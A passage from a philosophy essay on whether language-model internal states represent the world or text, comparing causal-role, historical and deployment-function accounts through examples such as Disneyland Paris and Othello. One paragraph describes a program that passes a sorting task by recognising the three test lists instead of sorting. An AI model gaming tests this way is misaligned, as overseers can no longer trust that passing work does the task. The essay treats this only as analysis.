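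This matters because what a computer does may differ from what people write and believe. In Python 3, for instance, rounding 2.5 to the nearest whole number gives 2, because the language rounds halves to the nearest even number, but many people expect 3. A program that assumes 3 fails any test that depends on the result, however many raters would have approved of it. In the formula above, R_C and R_P become the rates at which two programs pass, which depend on what the computer does. A state that carries information about how Python rounds would survive because of a fact about Python.

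The claim that fine-tuning directs states towards human beliefs seems too general because, for programs, training can favour the facts even when everyone involved is mistaken about them.

Rewards for checked answers in mathematics are a mixed case. Often the software compares the model's answer with a stored one. If the stored answer is wrong, training rewards the error, as it would if a human rater held the same false belief. Other software does the mathematics itself, so the reward depends on whether the solution is right. For example, it can check whether x = 3 solves x² − 2x − 3 = 0 by substituting 3 and getting 9 − 6 − 3 = 0.

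Neither kind of reward gives much reason to think that the landmark state is about the world rather than text. A program can't calculate where a theme park is, so it has to consult a record that somebody made.

The frog's problem also arises when tests determine what training rewards. Suppose a model must write a program that sorts lists, and the tests use only three lists. A program that just recognises those three and prints the right results will pass, as will one that sorts. Training would reward a state that tracks what the tests check as much as one that tracks what sorting requires. More varied tests would distinguish the two states more often, but for any finite set, some programs will pass without doing the task.

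A model's ability to run code also weakens Cojocariu's objection about coupling. When a model can run a program and read the result before continuing, its later states depend on what the computer has just done. For example, Python 2 rounds 2.5 to 3, whereas Python 3 rounds it to 2, so switching versions would change the result and then the model's state, just as removing the fly stops the frog's signal. Although the result reaches the model as text, the fly reaches the frog as light, and nobody concludes from this that frogs represent only light. Cojocariu's objection still holds in that the model has nothing at stake, since failing a test doesn't threaten its survival, but teleosemantic theories that accept learning as a source of functions don't require it to have anything at stake.

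### What causal roles can settle

On the causal-role account, the history of rewards is irrelevant, and experiments on the finished model can rule out some of the textual descriptions.

The simplest text-based interpretation is that the state records which words have appeared near the landmark's name. To test this, a researcher could invent a café, whose name appears in no training text, and tell the model that it is next door to the Louvre. If the model forms the Paris state at the café's name and uses it to answer that the nearest large river is the Seine, the state isn't a record of the words that have appeared near that name. If the model is using the state, replacing it with the Rome state should change the answer to the Tiber.

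*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026) used controlled inputs in which a model might receive evidence of a horse in the environment and then have to predict the word "horse" in a sentence. The researchers compared matching and mismatching evidence to look for the parts of the model that produce the right prediction. They found that most modern architectures, including transformers, learn the connection between the evidence and the word. This is evidence against the view that models only associate words with words. However, the evidence of a horse is itself part of the model's input, so someone who thinks that a model represents only its inputs could accept the result and say that the model has connected two kinds of input.

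More sophisticated textual descriptions are much harder to rule out. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, so if a row reads "mine, theirs, empty", I can play in the empty square. If an intervention on the internal board in the Othello experiments changes the first disc to "theirs", the model should stop predicting that move. This could mean that the state represents the board. But because the intervention also changes which token may legally come next, the state could instead represent a pattern of legal tokens and have nothing to do with discs.

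We can partly separate these two descriptions. Two boards may allow the same moves now but different moves later. If the model's state distinguishes them, and swapping the state affects its predictions several moves on, then the state carries more than a list of legal next tokens. But we can expand the textual description to include this by saying that the state represents the whole pattern of legal continuations, from the next move to the end of the game.

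Interventions can't settle whether the model represents the board or the pattern of continuations. Any difference between two boards that affects a later move is also a difference in the pattern of continuations, so every intervention that changes one changes the other. Some differences affect no later move, such as the colour of a disc that can no longer trap anything or be trapped. Only a description of the board includes these differences, but the model's predictions don't depend on them, so they have no causal role in predicting moves.

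The capacity we want to explain can settle whether the contents are about the world or about text. If it is the capacity to continue strings of symbols, the pattern of continuations is enough. If it is the capacity to play Othello with somebody, the tokens name squares, and the model's internal state represents which discs are on them. Geiger and colleagues suggest that internal states inherit content from a network's inputs and outputs. This too gives the state content about the board if we have already decided that the tokens are about squares.

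When a company deploys the model as a chatbot to answer travellers' questions, that use makes location the relevant content of the landmark state, because the travellers want to reach the park. A linguist who uses the same model to study which names go together can reasonably describe the same state in terms of names, and neither the company nor the linguist is mistaken about how the model works.

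We can also choose between "board position" and "legal continuations" as the content of the model's state by asking which description is more useful. A description of an Othello board needs one of three values for each of 64 squares, whereas a list of legal continuations would be astronomically long. The board description also makes it simple to predict what an intervention will do, even for positions that no legal game can reach. These are good reasons to prefer "board position" when explaining the model, but they aren't evidence of a further fact about what the state represents.

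Mace (2025), in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, describes accounts of representation in the brain that avoid disputes about indeterminate content by treating content pragmatically while insisting that the vehicles are real. To show that a vehicle is real, researchers have to find the same pattern in different systems, and Mace objects that it is unclear what measure makes two patterns the same. This objection is more pressing for language models, because two training runs can store the same information in different units, and a sufficiently flexible translation can find almost any variable in almost any network.

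We may also have no word for the most useful description of a state's content. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because its training differs so much from our own lives. Perhaps the Paris state responds to the Eiffel Tower, Disneyland and the palace at Versailles, but not to an office block inside the city limits. It would then be a fairly good guide to where people go on a trip to Paris, but a poor guide to which places are in the city. Calling its response to Disneyland an error would assume that the state was supposed to respond only to places inside the city limits.

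## When an output is wrong, has an internal state misrepresented anything?

A traveller asks a chatbot which town Disneyland Paris is in, and it answers "Paris". The answer is wrong, but this doesn't show that any state inside the model misrepresented anything. The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a model that gives "Chessy" a probability of 0.9 will produce something else one time in ten. The model may also carry no information about where theme parks are. Harding counts this as having no representation rather than a false one. Or the model may have a state that correctly puts the park in Chessy, while its later layers predict that a holidaymaker would write "Paris".

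It is harder to say what has gone wrong when the internal state itself represents the park as being in Paris, and does so because the training text placed it there.

### A popular falsehood

Suppose that a corpus contains the traveller's question many times. The next token is "Paris" 70% of the time and "Chessy" the other 30%, and a model trained on this corpus gives the two names the same probabilities. (The figures are invented, and each name counts as one token.) A researcher then uses Harding's correcting intervention to move the state towards the truth. The probabilities reverse:

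| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability of "Chessy" | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Expected next-token loss | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Loss on the true answer | 1.20 | 0.36 |

The loss on the true answer depends only on the probability of "Chessy". The expected next-token loss is an average over the corpus, where "Paris" is the more common answer:

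$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.3\ln 0.3) \approx 0.61 \qquad -(0.7\ln 0.3 + 0.3\ln 0.7) \approx 0.95$$

On Harding's test, a state misrepresents a property if correcting the state improves the output by the task's measure. The correction makes the model better at answering the question, so the state misrepresented the park's location relative to that task. But the state misrepresented nothing relative to next-token prediction, because the correction makes the model worse at it.

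The test has to average over texts here because single texts give inconsistent results. If a text continues with "Chessy", the correction lowers the loss on that token from 1.20 to 0.36. If it continues with "Paris", the correction raises the loss by the same amount. If we judged one text at a time, the same state after the same question would count as misrepresenting the location in 30% of texts and not in the rest.

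The size of the correction can also matter. Suppose a poorly trained model gives "Chessy" a probability of only 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.76. Correcting the state until the probability reaches 0.3 lowers the loss to 0.61, but correcting it until the probability reaches 0.7 raises the loss to 0.95. The small correction improves the model's predictions only because it brings them closer to what people write. A researcher who tried only that correction might conclude that the state was misrepresenting the park's location even for the purpose of predicting text.

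### The task supplies the standard

On the causal-role account, both measures of loss are legitimate and neither has priority. Someone explaining how the model predicts text will conclude that the state performs its role well, while someone explaining why travellers get wrong answers will conclude that it misrepresents the location. Harding allows the second choice because the tasks we want to explain need not be ones that developers trained the model to perform. The standard of error therefore depends on which task the researcher chooses to explain, and the model's weights don't determine that choice.

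The researcher doesn't choose the property's true value, though. Once the property is the park's location, that value is Chessy whatever the task is. The task determines only whether a false state counts as an error, and a true state never counts as one. Suppose a quiz writer uses the model to find tempting wrong answers and wants the output "Paris". The correction then raises the loss on that output from 0.36 to 1.20, so the state doesn't count as misrepresenting the location for her purposes. A state that put the park in Chessy wouldn't count as misrepresenting the location either, because it would need no correction.

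This makes Harding's test more useful for explaining failures than for finding falsehoods. Suppose someone sets her kitchen clock five minutes fast so that she will catch her train. The clock shows the wrong time, but correcting it would make her late, so by Harding's test it would not misrepresent the time relative to catching trains. Harding includes misrepresentation to explain why a model fails on an input, and a harmless falsehood explains no failure. But a theory of content should still allow a state to be both false and useful.

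### When training rewards the falsehood

A proper-function account takes its standard from the process that produced the state. Let p again be the probability of "Chessy" and z the model's score for it relative to "Paris". Averaged over the corpus, the loss changes with z at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dz} = p - 0.3$$

At p = 0.3 the rate is zero, so on average training doesn't change the model's answer. After the correction, the rate is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and further training on the same corpus would lower z until the model gave the popular answer again.

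According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, an optimisation process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it. If the goal is to predict this corpus, the model that prefers "Paris" pursues it normally and the corrected model pursues it abnormally.

This doesn't immediately show that the state is true, because selection can favour a mechanism that produces many false signals. A bird is better off wasting some energy by flying off at every shadow than risking death by ignoring one hawk. On Millikan's theory, most of the nervous bird's alarms are false, because the alarm mechanism survived thanks to the few occasions when there was a hawk.

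The state at the park's name has no history of such successes, because the park was never in Paris. If the state's content depends on what made the state useful in training, it is something like "people usually answer 'Paris'", which is true.

Someone who thinks the content is about the world could point out that training shaped the same computations on thousands of other landmarks, and that the usual answer was true for nearly all of them. Perhaps the computations have the general function of carrying locations, and fail to perform it for this park. But where the usual answer differed from the true one, training followed the usual one, so what people usually write explains the state for every landmark, including this park.

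Later training can change whether an internal state misrepresents something. Suppose developers reward the model only for answers checked against a map, covering thousands of landmarks but never Disneyland Paris. The model's computations could then acquire the function of carrying information about landmarks' locations. If so, the state for Disneyland Paris would misrepresent the park's location, because the new training hadn't yet corrected it.

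The historical account can treat a popular falsehood as a misrepresentation only if some part of training favoured the truth. If a model trained only to predict text gives a traveller such a falsehood, its history doesn't support the claim that it misrepresented anything.

### Deployment functions

A third proposal takes the standard from people's purposes. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* introduced deployment functions to replace historical ones in theories of what AI systems represent. The European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's *ESPP 2026 Book of Abstracts* (2026) lists its author as Iwan Williams, who also wrote the essay on structural correspondences. His PhilPeople profile, *Iwan Williams*, lists nine publications, none of them a full paper on deployment functions. He is due to speak on "Doing without historical functions in representational explanations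 of AI" at the Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence's *Workshop on Functions and Representations in AI Systems* in November 2026.

A part of a system gets its deployment function from what it contributes to the purpose for which people design, deploy or use the system. If a travel company deploys a chatbot to tell people where landmarks are, and one of the chatbot's internal states contributes by carrying each landmark's location, then carrying the location is that state's deployment function. When the state wrongly places Disneyland Paris in Paris, it fails to perform that function and so misrepresents the location.

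The Roman concrete example supports the claim that parts nobody knows about can have functions. The concrete's minerals help it resist fractures but don't represent anything, so the claim about content also depends on the idea that a part's function can be to carry information.

Williams holds that an account of functions for this purpose should meet three requirements:

- *Normativity.* A part that doesn't make its characteristic contribution should count as malfunctioning, and not just as playing a different causal role.
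- *Misrepresentation.* The account should explain how a state can represent something falsely.
- *Explanatory relevance.* The functions should be ones that matter to what interpretability researchers are trying to explain.

He accepts that historical functions meet the first two, but he thinks causal-role functions do not meet the first. He prefers deployment functions to historical ones because of the third.

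For the popular falsehood, the proposal leads to the same answer as Harding's test with question answering as the task, but the standard now comes from the company and the travellers instead of whoever is running the experiment.

The two approaches can also give different answers. Suppose the traveller's message mentions that the park's station is in Chessy, and the model copies the right answer from the message even though its location state still encodes "Paris". Correcting the state might not improve the output, so on Harding's test it wouldn't misrepresent anything on this input. On Williams's proposal, the state still fails to perform its function, even though copying from the message makes up for the failure. Williams's verdict is more useful here, because the company can use it to predict what will happen when a message doesn't mention Chessy.

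The word "characteristic" matters in the first requirement because, if a part's function were just whatever it contributes on a given occasion, a part that contributed nothing would have no function to fail at. The state for Disneyland Paris can fail because states like it succeed for the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. If a model's landmark states did not match the location of any landmark, they would make no characteristic contribution to answering travellers' questions. They would therefore have no function of carrying locations and would not misrepresent any. The system would still fail to do what people want, but the proposal would not attribute that failure to any part.

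Garson, in *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, argues that causal-role theories need history to explain dysfunction. Someone might raise the same objection to deployment functions, since a part's characteristic contribution sounds like what it has usually done in the past. Conley (2025), in *Functions and History*, replies that Garson misinterprets the ahistorical theories he criticises. The objection also has a practical answer for a language model, because its weights stay fixed. A researcher can run the model on a thousand landmarks and find out what the state normally contributes without knowing anything about its past. The choice of landmarks matters, but the company's purpose gives some guidance, since the sample can include the places that travellers ask about.

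### Whose purpose, and when?

The quiz writer and the traveller can use the same chatbot. The traveller wants to know where the park is, and the quiz writer wants an answer that many people will wrongly believe. Williams's definition mentions design, deployment and use without ranking them, so the chatbot has both functions. The state misrepresents the park's location for the traveller, but it contributes successfully for the quiz writer by supplying the popular answer.

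We could rank the purposes and let only one determine the content. Putting the company first would have strange results if it had deployed the chatbot to sell hotel rooms in central Paris, because a false answer might serve that purpose better than a true one. Putting the designers first would often leave a question about a theme park unsettled, because their purpose in building a general-purpose model is too vague. It seems better to accept that the state misrepresents the location for the traveller but not for the quiz writer.

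*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) discusses a simpler device with the same feature, the bent metal strip inside a thermostat. The strip measures temperature because someone put it there for that purpose, so it is a representation *for us*. If we used the thermostat for something else, the strip would seem to lose that function. For language models, this dependence on purpose brings Williams's proposal closer to the causal-role account. A deployment-function claim is incomplete until someone names the people whose purpose counts, much as a causal-role claim is incomplete until someone names a task. The proposal adds that somebody actually has the purpose and can be let down.

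Design is enough to give a model's states functions, even if nobody deploys the model. If developers build a chatbot to answer questions and then decide not to release it, its states can still have functions that contribute to answering questions. So can the states of a base model built as the first stage of a chatbot, whose design purpose may include true answers even though its training so far has rewarded only popular ones. Nobody designed the accidental copy of Pythia-1b, so its states would not have functions until someone used it.

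A state can also be much older than the use that gives it a function. Suppose a base model finishes training in March, and researchers use it until June only to measure how well it predicts text. In June, a travel company starts using it to answer questions. The weights have not changed, but the state for Disneyland Paris now misrepresents the park's location, though it did not before June.

It isn't very surprising that a state's function can change without any internal change. A woman can become a widow without anything changing inside her, and a stone can become a doorstop in the same way. It is more surprising that content can change like this, if content is supposed to explain what goes on inside the model. The computation that leads to "Paris" is the same in June as in March, so the new content can't be a cause of it. But the new content can explain why the company's customers end up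 in the wrong town.

Toyoshima and Koslicki note that people use the term "artifactual function" very differently across contexts. A proposal that lets design, deployment and use all confer functions retains some of that variety. The three usually confer the same function on an ordinary tool such as a screwdriver, but they often won't on a general-purpose language model, because its makers build it without knowing most of what people will do with it.

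### Slips and re-used states

The accounts agree about some wrong answers. Suppose a model usually gets the Colosseum right, but in the sentence "The Colosseum, my Parisian aunt's favourite ruin, is in", the word "Parisian" moves the state into the Paris range. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and "Rome" 0.2. If 95% of sentences like this continue with "Rome" and 5% with "Paris", a correction that swaps the two probabilities lowers the expected next-token loss from 1.54 to 0.29 and the loss on the true answer from 1.61 to 0.22. The state therefore misrepresents the Colosseum's location relative to both the training task of predicting the next token and the travel company's task of giving the true answer.

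Misrepresentation is a fault in what a state conveys on one occasion, and it can occur even when the mechanism behind the state is working properly. Letting nearby words influence a landmark's state probably improves predictions more often than it harms them, so the weights may be working as they normally do when the state is wrong. A healthy eye can likewise produce an optical illusion.

A re-used state is harder to assess. Suppose pre-training produced a number state for choosing verbs, and a company then uses the model, without further training, to check stock from written notes. One note, about a single pair of scissors, reads "The scissors are in the drawer". When asked whether the drawer contains more than one item, the model uses the number state and answers "yes".

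On the proper-function account, the state misrepresents nothing. Its function is to carry the subject's grammatical number, which is plural. The output is wrong because later computations treat grammatical number as a count.

On Williams's proposal, the answer depends on how we describe the state's contribution. If the state helps the company by carrying the number of objects, it misrepresents the scissors. If it helps by carrying grammatical number, which usually matches the number of objects, then the state is correct and the scissors are an exception to that match. The two descriptions predict nearly the same answers across the company's other notes. Under the definition, we look for what the state does that contributes, but the state carried both kinds of number whenever the stock check went well.

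Harding's test may give no result, because one direction in the activations might carry both the number of objects and grammatical number. In that case, no intervention can correct the number of objects without changing grammatical number, so the control condition fails.

The table shows whether the state misrepresented anything according to each account. The last column assumes that the people using the model want true answers.

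| | Causal role in predicting text | Causal role in answering questions | Proper function from pre-training | Deployment function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular falsehood | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| One-off slip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Re-used state | No | Possibly no result | No | Depends on how we describe its contribution |

### Which notion does interpretability need?

Williams describes the concerns of interpretability researchers as "largely ahistorical". These researchers want to predict when a model will fail, reduce harmful behaviour and build models that serve people better. All of these aims concern what people use the model for now.

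A model's purpose determines what counts as a failure, and experiments on the finished model can show which state leads to it. The model's training history can help researchers predict other failures. Suppose two models both say that Disneyland Paris is in Paris, one because its training data contained that mistake and the other because of an odd phrase in the question. We would expect the first to repeat the mistake however the question is worded, and to make similar mistakes wherever a popular belief is false. The second would probably answer correctly without that phrase. Testing could reveal the same difference, but only on the questions researchers thought to include.

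This doesn't refute Williams's theory of content. A state's history can help us predict when it will be false without determining what it represents, just as knowing that a witness learned about an accident from the newspapers helps us guess which details she will get wrong. This predictive value suggests that even researchers who care only about present use have a reason to study training.

Engineers draw on all three notions when they repair a model. The purpose determines what a successful repair would achieve, and causal roles show where to make it. In the scissors example, changing the number state could spoil the model's verbs, so it would be better to change the connection that uses grammatical number as a count. History helps to predict whether a repair will last. The corrected answer about Disneyland Paris would soon disappear if the developers went back to training on the original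 corpus.

A deployment function can't explain why a state exists if the state formed before that use began. A company's purpose in June can't have caused a state that formed by March. The purpose can influence later training, for example if the company reports wrong answers and the developers train the model on corrections. But that training also gives the improved state a proper function, which then explains why the state exists. Some states are by-products of training, so even the training history may not give a state a function.

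### One notion or several?

One option, already familiar in biology, is for researchers to use whichever notion fits their question. Godfrey-Smith argued that biologists need both historical and causal-role functions, since they sometimes ask why a trait exists and sometimes how it works. Baker and colleagues similarly hold that different concepts of representation support different research projects. In their example, detailed information about the texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat looking for the way through, but useful if the rat decides to climb out. Whether a state carries useful information depends on the task, so the answer keeps changing for a system that takes on new tasks, as language models do with almost every prompt.

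Insisting on a single, historical notion of representation would also cause problems. Hacohen (2022), in *The Problem with Appealing to History in Defining Neural Representations*, argues that historical accounts have anti-representationalist consequences for neuroscience, where representations seem to play a major role in many explanations. Interpretability researchers would face a similar problem with closed models, because they couldn't say what a state represents without knowing the model's training history, which they usually can't inspect.

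The main argument against using several notions of representation is that people will switch from one to another. One researcher shows that changing a state changes a model's answers about location. A second cites this as evidence that training selected the state for carrying locations, and a third concludes that the state is defective because it gets Disneyland Paris wrong. All three say that the state "represents location", but the experiment establishes only the first claim. A developer could also excuse an error this way, answering the traveller's complaint by saying that the state did exactly what training produced it to do, which may be true but doesn't help the traveller.

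Comparisons with brains raise a related difficulty. In another abstract in the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology volume, Dimitri Coelho Mollo sets out three options: our best theories of biological representation might apply to AI systems unchanged, apply with important changes, or need replacing with substantially different ones. He thinks the first is unlikely to work. The third might be fruitful, but it could turn out to be no different from the second, or it could separate the study of AI from the cognitive science methods that researchers now borrow. Deployment functions seem to belong to the third option. If a frog's signal represents food because of the frog's ancestry, and a model's state represents a location because of what travellers want, we may learn little about models from discovering how frogs represent things.

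None of these questions is close to settled. Williams takes part in *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a Danish research programme at the Pioneer Center for Artificial Intelligence. Its research questions still include how the functions of a model's parts relate to its training objective and to the intentions of its designers and users.

Researchers can at least avoid sliding between standards by naming the standard each time. For example, they can say that a state misrepresents the location of Disneyland Paris relative to answering travellers' questions, or relative to what post-training rewarded. This adds a few words, but it prevents most of the bad inferences and lets readers tell which evidence would count against the claim.

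Once the standard is explicit, "the state misrepresents the park's location" may mean little more than "the state puts the park in the wrong town, and correcting it would give travellers better answers". That can be enough for an engineer who wants to know how the model works and where it fails people. But a philosopher who wants to know whether the model's states are about anything in their own right, as the frog's signal seems to be, will object that a standard borrowed from travellers can't answer that question. The philosopher therefore has a reason to keep asking what the states were selected for, even when the answer is no use to the travel company.
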